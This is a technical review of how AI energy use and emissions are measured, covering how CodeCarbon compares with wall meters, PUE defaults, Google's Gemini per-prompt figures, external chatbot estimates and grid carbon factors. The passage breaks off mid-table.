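Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, measured the energy 50 pretrained models used for inference on a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. Thirty image classifiers ran for two minutes each, and 20 language models answered questions for 15 minutes each. Each result is the average of three runs.

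The reference was the workstation's total energy, measured with a basic LogiLink household meter. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each run, and software read the digits. This set-up is cheap to copy, but the display's resolution limits accuracy on short runs. A two-minute run at 300 watts uses 10 watt-hours, so the error could be up to 10% if the display shows only whole watt-hours.

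CodeCarbon 3.0.1 tracked the differences between models well but always read too low, usually by 20% to 30% and often by more than 100 watts. Fischer expects the error to grow with running time. At steady power, that is true of the error in watt-hours but not of the percentage error.

Fischer also tested estimating energy as a fixed 300 watts multiplied by running time. This estimate was up to about 40% too high for small models and 40% too low for large ones, and was closest for mid-sized models. The largest power draw was 534 watts, from a language model with 24 billion parameters.

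The 300-watt figure came from the ML CO2 Impact calculator, but *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) lists the RTX 4090's TDP as 450 watts. Using 450 watts would reduce the error at 534 watts from 44% too low to 16% too low. For a small model whose estimate was 40% too high, however, the machine must have drawn about 214 watts, so an estimate of 450 watts would be 110% too high. The wrong rating therefore made the fixed estimate look better for small models. The estimate was close for mid-sized models because the whole workstation happened to draw about 300 watts, although the figure was meant to describe only the card.

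Fischer then ran the image classifiers on the processor alone, and both methods' errors were more than ten times as large for nearly all configurations. In the most extreme case for CodeCarbon, the error was 5,225 joules per 1,000 images on the processor and 12 on the graphics card. These errors are in joules, not percentages of the true figure, and a processor usually needs much more energy than a graphics card to classify the same images. If it needed 20 times as much and CodeCarbon underestimated by 25% on both, the error in joules would also be 20 times as large. The results therefore show that CodeCarbon misses more energy per image on processor-only jobs, but not that it misses a larger share of the total.

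### Can a correction recover the missing energy?

If a tracker always missed the same share of the energy, users could multiply its result by a fixed factor. Fischer suggests that developers could build constant corrections into their tools. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on artificial intelligence in education, already puts CodeCarbon's usual shortfall at about 20%.

Bouza Heguerte and colleagues' measurements show how a fixed factor can fail even on one server. They trained their image-denoising network on the DGX-1 with three batch sizes and measured the energy with both CodeCarbon and the meter:

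| Batch size | Running time | CodeCarbon | Meter | CodeCarbon's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 min 54 s | 252 Wh | 391 Wh | 64% |
| 64 | 16 min 29 s | 184 Wh | 280 Wh | 66% |
| 128 | 10 min 30 s | 246 Wh | 320 Wh | 77% |

CodeCarbon reported almost the same energy use for the smallest and largest batches, but the meter measured 22% more for the smallest than for the largest. Much of the power that CodeCarbon misses is drawn all the time, so it misses the most energy on the slowest run.

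Adding a fixed number of watts works better here. The missing power averages between about 320 and 420 watts in the three runs, and adding 350 watts for the length of each run brings all three CodeCarbon figures to within 4% of the meter. But the 350 watts comes from the same three runs, so this is not an independent test. The figure would also be far too high for a desktop.

A correction for a server whose load varies widely would need both a fixed number of watts and a percentage increase. Jay and colleagues fitted a straight line to their power readings and found that for each extra watt the tools reported, power at the wall rose by 1.17 watts in the processor benchmarks and 1.18 in the graphics-card benchmarks. They attribute the extra power to equipment such as fans and the power supply, and warn that the correction might have to be worked out for each machine.

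Corrections become harder when a model runs on several cards. In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction for Parallelized LLM Inference with PIE-P*, Dutt, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran language models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on a server with a 32-core AMD processor, four NVIDIA RTX A6000 cards and an external Watts Up Pro meter. They tried to predict the server's total energy from the cards' NVML readings using regression, which fits a formula to examples where both values are known.

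The average error ranged from 28.5% to 44.2%, depending on the model. For models left out of the fitting, it was 47% to 57%. A constant percentage shortfall would not cause such errors, because the regression would correct for it.

Dutt and colleagues point to communication between the cards. When each layer of a model is split across cards, the cards must exchange partial results and wait for one another. In the Vicuna family of models, the share of total energy used by this communication ranged from 14% for a small model on two cards to 35% for a larger one on four. Their program, PIE-P, models the exchanges separately and had average errors of about 13% to 18%.

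In the same tests, CodeCarbon's average error was 28% when each layer was split across cards, 37% when different cards held different layers, and 30% when each card held a full copy of the model. Dutt and colleagues suspect that CodeCarbon takes readings too slowly to capture the exchanges between cards. But Fischer found a shortfall of 20% to 30% with a single card, which has no such exchanges, so much of the error could come from equipment that CodeCarbon does not cover. Without any fitting, CodeCarbon did at least as well as most of the fitted predictions, which suggests that part of the regression's error came from the choice of formula.

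### Why the studies reach different verdicts

The table compares CodeCarbon's results because it is the only tracker that all six studies tested.

| Study | Machine | Jobs | Reference | CodeCarbon's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay and colleagues | DGX-1, eight V100 cards | General computing benchmarks | Total energy | Closest of three Python trackers |
| Bouza Heguerte and colleagues | DGX-1, laboratory server and desktop | Training two image networks | Total energy | 80% to 102% of the meter |
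| Xu and colleagues | Server with eight V100 cards | Training three image networks | Total energy | 54% to 58% of the meter |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Desktop, one RTX 2080 Super in use | Training three image networks, fine-tuning BERT | Dynamic energy | Among the closest tools |
| Fischer | Workstation, RTX 4090 | Running 50 trained models | Total energy | Usually 20% to 30% low |
| Dutt and colleagues | Server, four RTX A6000 cards | Running language models on several cards | Total energy | Average error of 28% to 37% |

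Some of the disagreement is about what counts as accurate. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues compare CodeCarbon with other tools and call it the closest to the meter, though it reported only 80% of the metered energy in one job. Fischer compares it with the true total and treats a similar shortfall as a significant error. Both descriptions are reasonable. Rodriguez and colleagues' favourable result is not comparable with either, because their reference excludes idle power.

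CodeCarbon also changed between studies. Jay and colleagues used version 2.0.0, which had a high memory estimate for large servers. Fischer used version 3.0.1, released after CodeCarbon had replaced the rule behind that estimate. CodeCarbon (2025) lists a further fix, to its RAPL readings, in version 3.1.0, published in November 2025. Jay's and Fischer's results may therefore not hold for the current version.

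Trackers miss more power on a server with many fans and a high idle draw than on a desktop. CodeCarbon's old memory rule added 192 watts on a DGX-1 but only 12 on a desktop with 32 gigabytes, so the same version could appear much more accurate on one machine than on another. Half of the studies used the same type of server, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of studies on different hardware would.

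Later papers sometimes overstate what these tests show. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) cites Jay and colleagues and Bouza Heguerte and colleagues as demonstrating CodeCarbon's accuracy. Their results support using CodeCarbon to follow changes in power on one machine, but how closely it matched the meter on the DGX-1 depended on the memory rule.

Other researchers use CodeCarbon itself as the reference. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, CodeCarbon's energy measurement was typically 0.9 times EcoLogits' estimate across 31 runs of four models. EcoLogits was therefore about 11% too high if CodeCarbon was accurate, but 11% to 22% too low if CodeCarbon read 20% to 30% low, as it did on Fischer's machines.

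### What single-machine tests cannot show about data centres

None of the six studies tested a server with NVIDIA's H100 or a newer data-centre card. In a separate study, Kocher and colleagues used an H100 server but subtracted a fixed 811 watts for other equipment before comparing the meter with the software, so their results apply to the card's readings and not to the gap between a tracker and the wall. On an H100 server, the missing power could be higher than the 320 to 420 watts on the DGX-1, but it could still be a small share of the total if the cards are busy.

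The tests also gave each machine one known set of jobs, whereas a server in a data centre may run programs for several customers or answer many chatbot questions at once. Some tools divide the energy among programs. A wall meter cannot do this, so the divisions need their own test. Jay and colleagues ran two memory-heavy benchmarks together and used PowerAPI and Scaphandre to estimate how much processor power each program used. PowerAPI assigned more to one program and Scaphandre more to the other, and the researchers had no reference to show which was right.

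A training run spread over hundreds of servers also uses network switches and storage systems that have their own power supplies. A meter on one server does not measure the energy used by this equipment or by the building's cooling. Multiplying the average error measured on a workstation by the number of servers would not account for that energy.

Fischer notes that basic energy meters are not practical for clusters and data centres, and suggests using power distribution units that measure each outlet. Researchers could use these to check whether the gap between the tracker's estimate and the metered value is similar across many servers of the same type, which testing a single machine cannot show.

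## Which parts of the system does each figure count?

Some estimates include the building's cooling and the spare servers kept for busy periods, while others leave out even parts of the server running the workload. The table compares what some of the methods described above count with what a 2025 Google study counts. An accelerator is a chip that runs the neural network, such as a graphics card or one of Google's TPUs. "Rest of the server" means fans, disks, circuit boards and power-supply losses.

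| Method | Accelerator | Processor and memory | Rest of the server | Reserve machines | Cooling and power conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML CO2 Impact | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CodeCarbon, default settings | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Green Algorithms | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wall meter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google's full figure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No two rows are the same, so these methods would give different results for the same data-centre job even if every power figure were accurate.

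### Google's two figures for a Gemini prompt

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two energy figures for the median text prompt to Google's assistant, Gemini, in May 2025. The narrow figure, 0.10 watt-hours, counts only the accelerators, as many benchmarks do. The full figure is 0.24 watt-hours.

The researchers, who all work at Google, recorded each machine's power at its power supplies for a day or longer. They did this for every model behind the assistant, including small ones that sort and rank prompts. For each model, they calculated:

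**energy per prompt = Σ (machine power × hours allocated × PUE) ÷ number of prompts**

The hours allocated include time when a machine is reserved for the model but has nothing to do. The researchers then divided the result into four parts:

| Part | What it covers | Most efficient sites (Wh) | All sites (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | Reading the prompt and generating the answer | 0.10 | 0.14 |
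| Active processors and memory | The host computer that runs the accelerators | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | Capacity held for traffic peaks and breakdowns | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Overhead | Cooling, power conversion and other building loads | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sum | | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The narrow figure, 0.10 in the first row, leaves out the other three parts and also comes from different machines. Elsworth and colleagues took it from the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, to imitate a benchmark that keeps its accelerators busy. A busy accelerator handles many prompts at once, so each prompt takes a smaller share of the power the chip would draw anyway.

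How much of the 0.14 watt-hour gap comes from the choice of sites depends on the order of the calculation. Counting all four parts at the efficient sites raises the figure from 0.10 to 0.17 watt-hours, and including all sites then adds 0.07. If all sites are included first, the figure rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and the three missing parts then add 0.10. In either order, counting all four parts multiplies the figure by about 1.7, and including all sites multiplies it by about 1.4. Correcting the narrow figure only for the missing parts would therefore leave it about 29% too low.

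The researchers ranked the models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the prompt halfway along the ranking, and reported that model's average as the "median", rather than the middle value of all individual prompts. They did not use a simple mean because a few long prompts and little-used models consume a disproportionate amount of energy. For the same reason, multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would probably underestimate Gemini's total consumption.

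Even the full figure excludes training, data storage, the user's device and the network outside Google's data centres. It also excludes the network inside the data centres, whose energy use the researchers estimated to be negligible for a text prompt. The figure goes out of date quickly, since Google reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025.

Google's processors and memory add 43% to the energy of its accelerators, but this percentage varies. *Green Code or Costly Code?* (Emami, Weigell and colleagues, 2026) measured 11 language models as they wrote and improved programs on a server with two NVIDIA L40 cards. At default settings, the processors and memory added between 22% and 46% to the cards' energy, and the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, had the largest addition. Two models on the same machine can therefore need different multipliers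 to account for the rest of the server.

### Cooling and power conversion

Tools differ in their default PUE. CodeCarbon's is 1.0 and ML CO2 Impact has none, so neither includes the building's overhead. Some other tools use 1.58, and Green Algorithms uses 1.67.

The two higher defaults match old results from an annual survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 1.58 for 2018, 1.67 for 2019 and 1.52 for 2026. The average fell back to 1.59 in 2020, so the 2019 jump probably reflects which operators answered the survey that year and not a real change in the world's data centres.

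The survey average gives a small, old facility the same weight as a huge new one. According to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the 2026 average falls from 1.52 to 1.36 when larger facilities get proportional weight. The weighted value is a better guess for a job whose location is unknown, because large facilities do more of the computing. The table shows what each value does to a job that uses 100 kWh of computing energy:

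| PUE | Where it comes from | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | CodeCarbon's default | 100 kWh |
| 1.09 | Average of Google's data centres | 109 kWh |
| 1.36 | 2026 survey, weighted by size | 136 kWh |
| 1.52 | 2026 survey, unweighted | 152 kWh |
| 1.58 | Default in some tools (2018 survey) | 158 kWh |
| 1.67 | Default in Green Algorithms (2019 survey) | 167 kWh |

For a job in a typical Google data centre, assuming a PUE of 1.67 makes the total 53% too high, while assuming 1.0 makes it only 8% too low. In a facility with the 2026 average PUE of 1.52, assuming 1.67 makes the total 10% too high and assuming 1.0 makes it 34% too low. The provider's own PUE for the site is better than any default.

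A high PUE can also hide a tool's failure to count some of the energy used inside the server. In Bouza Heguerte and colleagues' two-hour test, CodeCarbon reported 1.68 kWh, while the wall meter measured 2.10 kWh. A PUE of 1.25 would have made the two figures equal, but the missing energy went to equipment inside the server, and PUE is meant to cover equipment outside it. In a data centre, the metered 2.10 kWh would still need to be multiplied by the site's PUE.

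Users can also count the overhead twice. CodeCarbon applies PUE to the processor, graphics card and memory separately before adding them up, so the component figures in its output already include the overhead. Someone who sets PUE to 1.5 and then multiplies those figures by 1.5 has in effect used a PUE of 2.25.

### Manufacturing, training and failed runs

PUE covers only electricity that the data centre uses while the machines are running. To include embodied emissions, an analyst usually assigns a workload a share of the hardware's embodied emissions equal to the share of the hardware's working life that the workload uses. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, put the emissions from making one graphics card at about 300 kg of CO2-equivalent.

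Suppose a card runs constantly for four years and draws 400 watts. Its manufacturing emissions, spread over those four years, come to about 8.6 grams an hour. On a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the card's electricity emits 160 grams an hour, so manufacturing makes up 5% of the total. At 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is typical of France, the electricity emits only 12 grams an hour and manufacturing makes up 42%. If the card ran only half the time, the manufacturing emissions per working hour would double.

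Google's figures show the same effect. Elsworth and colleagues estimate about 0.033 grams of CO2-equivalent per prompt, of which 0.010 grams, or 30%, comes mainly from making the hardware. They use a carbon factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which credits Google for the clean energy it buys. Using the local grids' average of 345 grams instead would reduce the hardware's share to about 11%.

Training raises a similar problem, because its energy has to be divided among all the answers the model will ever give. If training a model took 10 gigawatt-hours (an invented figure), it would add 1 watt-hour to each answer over 10 billion answers, but only 0.01 over a trillion. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper that proposes accounting rules for companies, includes training. In its worked example, training makes up 32% to 56% of the emissions, depending on how many tokens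 the model processes in its lifetime, a number that no developer of a leading model publishes.

The reported energy of training also depends on whether the analyst counts failed and preparatory runs. Green Algorithms has a scaling factor for repeated runs, and Wang and colleagues' formula has a factor for restarts and debugging, but the analyst has to supply both numbers. A tracker records only the runs in which the user started it. If a team tracks the final run but not the 20 trials before it, the report can be accurate for that run and still miss most of the project's energy use.

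Coignion and colleagues counted nearly all of these layers in a model of every text-to-video service in the world for 2026. In their model, generating one video takes 24.4 watt-hours of graphics-card energy, but the services' total electricity use comes to about 100 watt-hours per video. About two thirds of that total goes to generating videos, including idle cards and building overhead. The other third goes to training, including an allowance for preliminary and failed runs, and storage adds almost nothing. The training share is less certain than the generation share because the researchers scaled it up from a few published runs of small open models.

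### Dividing a shared machine

When several programs share a machine, someone also has to decide how much of its energy to attribute to each. If two people track their own jobs on the same server in CodeCarbon's default "machine" mode, each person's report includes the energy of both people's jobs.

The "process" mode solves only part of this problem. It estimates a program's share of the processor from the processor time the operating system records, but it still counts all of the graphics card's energy toward the tracked run, because the card's reading covers the entire device. If two training jobs share a card that uses 0.3 kWh in an hour, each job's report includes the full 0.3 kWh, so together they count it twice. The error matters because the card often uses most of the energy. It used 69% to 82% of the measured total in Emami and colleagues' experiments at default settings.

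Processor time is also a rough guide to energy. Suppose two programs each keep a core busy for one second, one at 3.6 gigahertz and the other at 1.8. Splitting the energy by processor time assigns half to each program, although the faster core completes twice as many clock cycles. Emami and colleagues criticise CodeCarbon for ignoring such differences and instead used Metrion, which reads the RAPL counters once a second and divides the energy according to each program's clock cycles, with corrections for changes in frequency and for programs that share a core. Metrion's extra detail also leaves more room for mistakes, and the researchers had to repeat their language-model runs after finding a bug in it.

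Even a perfect record of activity would not determine how to divide a server's idle power among the jobs running on it. In this invented example, a server draws 200 watts when idle. Anna's job adds 300 watts and Ben's adds 100, and both run for the same hour, so the server uses 600 watt-hours.

| Rule | Anna | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the whole machine to each job | 600 Wh | 600 Wh | 1,200 Wh |
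| Charge only the energy each job added | 300 Wh | 100 Wh | 400 Wh |
| Divide the idle energy equally | 400 Wh | 200 Wh | 600 Wh |
| Divide the idle energy in proportion to the added energy | 450 Wh | 150 Wh | 600 Wh |

The same readings give Ben a figure from 100 to 600 watt-hours, depending on the rule. A university adding up the energy of all its research groups needs a rule whose shares sum to the real total, such as either of the last two. Assigning only dynamic energy would leave out the server's 200 watt-hours of idle energy.

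Google divides each model's total energy by its number of prompts, so it doesn't have to separate the energy used by simultaneous prompts. This average includes all the energy used during idle time, but it assigns the same energy to a one-line reply as to a long essay from the same model.

### Estimating a chatbot's energy from outside

Outsiders who want a figure for a commercial chatbot can measure an openly available model on their own hardware, or they can calculate the energy from assumptions about the company's servers. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, took the second approach. All of them work at Microsoft, and the journal *Joule* published the study in 2026. Their basic formula is:

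**energy per answer (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (3.6 × tokens per second)**

The 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. "Tokens per second" is the server's combined speed for all the answers it is generating at once. The researchers took this speed from benchmarks of fully loaded servers. They assumed servers with eight or ten H100 cards that typically draw 70% of their maximum power, and a median answer length of 300 tokens. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, 10,000 random combinations of power, PUE and answer length gave a median of 0.31 watt-hours, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60.

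The energy estimate depends heavily on the combined speed. With a power of 7.14 kilowatts, a PUE of 1.2 and a speed of 2,300 tokens a second, generating 300 tokens takes 0.31 watt-hours. If the server had few requests and produced only 230 tokens a second at the same power, it would take 3.1 watt-hours. In practice the power would fall too, but probably by much less than the speed, as it did in Enskat and Wiesner's training tests.

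Oviedo and colleagues conclude that widely cited figures overstate the energy of large-scale services by 4 to 20 times, because they assume conditions unlike those of a busy service. That range comes from four comparisons:

| Earlier figure | Model | Earlier figure (Wh) | Oviedo and colleagues (Wh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by de Vries, 2023 | ChatGPT | 2.9 | 0.31 | 9 |
| Measurement by AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 | 0.09 | 11 |
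| Estimate by the International Energy Agency | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 21 |
| Estimate by the International Energy Agency | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | 0.63 | 4 |

Only one of the four earlier figures is a measurement. AI Energy Score, a project that rates models by their energy use, measured 1.72 watt-hours when processing one request at a time. Oviedo and colleagues reduced this to 1.01 because they assume lower numerical precision. The measurement covers only the graphics cards, while their own figure covers the whole server and the building, so the ratio would be higher than 11 if both covered the same things. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* repeats the 4-to-20 range as a finding about benchmarks, but both ends come from the agency's estimates.

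Benchmarks that process many requests together agree better with Oviedo and colleagues' estimates. One of these, ML.ENERGY, measured 0.21 watt-hours of graphics-card energy for Llama 3.1 405B. Adding energy for the rest of the server and the building in Google's proportions, but not for idle machines, raises that to about 0.33, close to the estimate of 0.39. For Mixtral 8x22B, the same adjustment raises the measurement from 0.11 to about 0.17, almost three times the estimate of 0.06. Oviedo and colleagues' method can therefore underestimate the energy some models use.

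The median of 0.31 watt-hours also leaves out idle machines. Oviedo and colleagues include them only when calculating the total for a whole service, where they multiply by 1.31 to cover uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Their total for a billion answers a day is 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 watt-hours per answer, more than twice the median. The factor of 1.31 explains only part of that difference, and most of the rest arises because long answers raise the average well above the median.

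Length matters even more for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. With a median of 5,000 output tokens, the researchers' estimate rises to 3.91 watt-hours. This may still be too low, because they assume servers keep their speed during very long answers, but real servers often slow down.

### Putting published figures on one boundary

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use to complete a task and records whether each includes the accelerators, the rest of the server, idle capacity, building overhead and manufacturing. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 count the accelerators and 112 count the rest of the server, but only one fully counts idle capacity. Five were published without any statement of what they include, among them the 0.34 watt-hours that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for an average ChatGPT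 query.

Bahi then converted the estimates to a common boundary, which covers the server and the building's overhead but not idle capacity or manufacturing. His rule has three cases:

- If an estimate counts the accelerators but not the rest of the server, he multiplies it by 1.72.
- If it counts the server but not the building's overhead, he multiplies it by 1.13, the median of four PUE values for large AI providers.
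- Otherwise, he leaves it unchanged, even if its boundary is unknown or wider than the common one.

After this step, 33 estimates for a short chatbot answer still ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, a factor of 100. The lowest is for an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the highest is de Vries's 2023 estimate for ChatGPT. Bahi then picked out five estimates that were for the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a typical large-scale service with a leading model. These ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours, a factor of 1.8.

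The five estimates agree because they describe similar models in similar conditions. The conversion left all five unchanged, so it did not cause the agreement. Across all 33 estimates, it widened the range slightly, because it raised de Vries's estimate from 2.9 to 3.3 and left the lowest one unchanged.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than five measurements would be, because only Google's figure is a measurement. Altman's came with no explanation, and the other three are calculations from assumed hardware and workloads. When Bahi added two more estimates, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the range grew to a factor of 4.

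The factor of 1.72 is Google's full figure of 0.24 divided by the 0.14 for active accelerators. The full figure includes idle machines, which Bahi's common boundary leaves out. Without them, the factor would be about 1.57. The difference hardly affects his results, because he applied the factor to only three estimates. A larger limitation is that applying it to other companies means assuming their servers divide energy as Google's do.

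Bahi tested the rule by multiplying Google's narrow figure of 0.10 by 1.72, which gives 0.17, or 72% of the full 0.24. He attributes the gap to the efficient sites behind the narrow figure. The factor comes from the same Google study, so the test could only reproduce the difference between the two groups of sites and does not show whether the factor works for another company. Bahi acknowledges that matching the boundaries also cannot correct for differences in how busy the machines are, how many requests they process together or which hardware they use.

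### Checking EcoLogits against CodeCarbon

In the *MÖVE* benchmark, the median ratio of CodeCarbon's figure to EcoLogits' estimate was 0.9, but the ratios for the 31 individual runs ranged from 0.3 to 9.1. The runs used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

Some of the spread came from the hardware. EcoLogits assumes cards like NVIDIA's A100, and the median ratio was 1.03 in runs on A100s but 0.63 on the smaller T4. The T4's TDP is 70 watts, compared with 300 for the A100. Energy probably fell less than the power rating because the T4 takes longer to finish the same work.

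The largest errors came from long inputs. EcoLogits counts only output tokens, so it leaves out the energy a model uses to process the prompt. In the three most extreme runs, where the models processed documents of about 19,000 words and generated about 42 tokens, CodeCarbon reported 1.9 to 9.1 times as much energy as EcoLogits. When the models generated longer summaries of the same documents, the ratio was close to 1.

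Two tools' estimates can also have a ratio near 1 even when they count different parts of the system. Elsworth and colleagues describe EcoLogits as including an average data-centre PUE, whereas CodeCarbon adds none by default. If the MÖVE researchers kept those settings and the PUE was 1.2, the median ratio for computing energy alone would be about 1.08 instead of 0.9.

The check also covers only models whose size is public. For a commercial model of undisclosed size, EcoLogits also has to use an assumed size, and the error could be much larger. Elsworth and colleagues report that EcoLogits gave 1.83 to 6.95 watt-hours for an answer of only 50 tokens, which is 8 to 29 times their own full figure for the median Gemini prompt.

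## Why does the same electricity produce different carbon figures?

Two tools can count the same equipment, agree on the energy it used and still report very different emissions, because they multiply that energy by different carbon factors. For a job that used 100 kWh, four of the factors in CodeCarbon's documentation give these results:

| Factor | Grams per kWh | Emissions from 100 kWh |
|---|---|---|
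| Vermont | 24 | 2.4 kg |
| United States | 350 | 35.0 kg |
| World average | 475 | 47.5 kg |
| West Virginia | 893 | 89.3 kg |

The job emits 37 times as much in West Virginia as in Vermont. CodeCarbon uses the world average carbon intensity when it has no better figure. That would make the result 20 times too high for a machine in Vermont and 47% too low for one in West Virginia.

### How CodeCarbon chooses a factor

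CodeCarbon tries six sources in a fixed order and uses the first one that gives a value:

1. a number the user has entered
2. CodeCarbon's own table of cloud regions, if the machine is in a region on the list
3. live data from Electricity Maps, a company that publishes carbon figures for electricity grids, if the user has an access token
4. a regional figure, for places in the United States, Canada, China, Sweden, Norway and Finland
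5. a national figure
6. the world average of 475 grams

The second source mainly helps users of Google's cloud, because Amazon and Microsoft don't publish carbon intensity for individual regions. If a cloud region is missing from the table, CodeCarbon logs a warning and tries the next three sources, using the machine's location. If the location is unavailable or the country code is invalid, it uses the world average.

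CodeCarbon's saved results don't record which source supplied the emission factor. Suppose two researchers run the same 100 kWh job in West Virginia. CodeCarbon correctly detects the state for the first researcher and reports 89.3 kg, but detects only the country for the second and reports less than half as much, in a file with the same layout. Dividing emissions by energy recovers the factor, but not its year or what it covers. CodeCarbon advises users who need to know the source to check the warnings in the log or enter a factor by hand. *GreenPassport* (Lu, 2026) proposes a stricter format for chatbot requests, which stores whether each factor is national or regional, annual or hourly, or backed by a clean-power certificate.

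The sources also define a carbon factor differently. CodeCarbon's national figures cover the full life cycle of electricity generation. Its figures for US states come from the Environmental Protection Agency and cover only the operation of power plants. Its figures for Chinese provinces count only CO2 and no other greenhouse gases. Switching between sources can therefore change what is counted as well as the location.

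### The area a factor covers

A national average can be a poor guide to the carbon intensity of the electricity that data centres use. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) traced the electricity sources of 403 very large data centres. The data centres' electricity had a carbon intensity of about 561 grams per kilowatt-hour, 52% above the US average of 369. At that intensity, a 100 kWh job would emit about 56 kg, while an estimate based on the national average would be about 37 kg.

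A carbon intensity figure for a smaller area isn't always better, because electricity crosses state borders. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that carbon intensity differs a little more than fivefold between US grid subregions, which can span several states, and 37-fold between individual states.

Carbon factors also differ in whether they describe the electricity generated in an area or the electricity consumed there, which matters when the area imports power. Suppose a region generates 40% of its electricity from hydropower at 20 grams per kilowatt-hour and imports the other 60% at 300 grams. The generation-based factor is 20 grams, which gives 2 kg for a 100 kWh job, while the consumption-based factor is 188 grams, which gives 18.8 kg. The agency's state figures are generation-based, so Vermont's 24 grams describes only the power plants in Vermont, although the state imports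 much of its electricity.

### The period a factor covers

A grid's emissions per kWh also change over the year. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, calculated factors for PJM, the largest US grid operator, whose territory includes the data centres of northern Virginia. The grid's average was about 350 grams per kWh in January 2025 and 270 to 300 in spring and autumn, when demand was low and nuclear and renewable plants supplied a larger share of the electricity. A 100 kWh job would emit about 35 kg in January and 27 to 30 kg in spring or autumn, but an annual factor would give the same figure for both.

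A grid's carbon factor can vary widely by the hour. On a hypothetical grid with a lot of solar power, the factor might be 200 grams per kilowatt-hour (kWh) at midday and 500 in the evening, with an annual average of 350. A job that uses 100 kWh would emit 20 kg at midday and 50 kg in the evening, but an annual factor would give 35 kg for both. A tool that uses live data captures this difference, but nobody can reproduce the result later unless the tool saves the factor.

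Factors also go out of date, which is probably one reason the French values in the six-tool comparison differed. Wang and colleagues use a world average of 445 grams per kWh for models whose location is unknown, citing the International Energy Agency. CodeCarbon uses 475 grams, from the same agency, so the two estimates for a 100 kWh job differ by 3 kg.

### The emissions a factor counts

A plant-only factor includes only the emissions released at the power plant as it generates electricity, so it is zero for nuclear, wind and solar power. A life-cycle factor adds emissions from building the plant and from extracting and transporting its fuel.

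Carbon figures differ partly because some count only emissions at the power plant, while others cover the full life cycle. Half of PJM's combined-cycle gas units, the most efficient type, emit less than 380 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour at the chimney, according to Shi and Yan. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses life-cycle values of 537 grams for gas and 25 for low-carbon sources. On a grid that is half gas and half low-carbon, the plant-only factor is 190 grams and the life-cycle factor is 281, so the estimate for a 100 kWh job is either 19 or 28 kg of CO2. Part of the gap may arise because the life-cycle value for gas includes less efficient plants.

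Life-cycle values for the same fuel also vary. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) quotes 820 grams for coal from a UN climate panel report, which is less than the 900 grams that PJM's median coal unit emits from burning alone. For gas, CodeCarbon's older table, which it still uses for Canadian provinces, gives 743 grams, 38% more than the 537 grams above.

Counting only CO2 changes the carbon figure most for gas-fired electricity, because wells and pipelines leak methane. A gas plant that emits 380 grams of CO2 to generate 1 kWh burns about 138 grams of methane. If another 2% leaks before reaching the plant, and each gram of methane counts as 28 grams of CO2, the leak adds 77 grams of CO2-equivalent. The 100 kWh job then emits 45.7 kg of CO2-equivalent instead of 38 kg of CO2. A CO2-only factor leaves out this methane even if it includes the CO2 from wells and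 pipelines.

### Average and marginal factors

All the factors so far are averages, which divide a grid's total emissions by its total electricity. A marginal factor covers only the plants that change their output when demand changes. These are usually gas or coal plants, because nuclear, wind and solar plants normally run as much as they can regardless of small changes in demand.

Shi and Yan modelled PJM's 682 fossil-fuel units for every hour of 2025. In January, the grid's emissions averaged 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, but adding 100 megawatts of demand caused an average of 650 grams for each additional kilowatt-hour. A 100 kWh job therefore emits 35 kg by the average factor and 65 kg by the marginal one. The true gap is probably smaller, because the model leaves out transmission limits and puts coal at the margin in 45% to 49% of hours in January and July. In PJM's published data, coal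 is at the margin in 21% to 28% of intervals.

Marginal factors can also be short-run or long-run. A short-run factor covers only plants that already exist. A long-run factor includes plants that companies build, or don't build, because of a lasting change in demand. If a new data centre leads to new plants that generate 70% of their electricity from wind and solar and 30% from gas at 380 grams per kilowatt-hour, its long-run factor is 114 grams (counting only chimney emissions), far below the short-run factor of 650 grams. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* describes long-run factors as arguably better suited to large, growing loads, but disputed and rarely used.

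Each kind of factor answers a different question:

| Question | Factor |
|---|---|
| What share of the grid's emissions belongs to this job? | Average |
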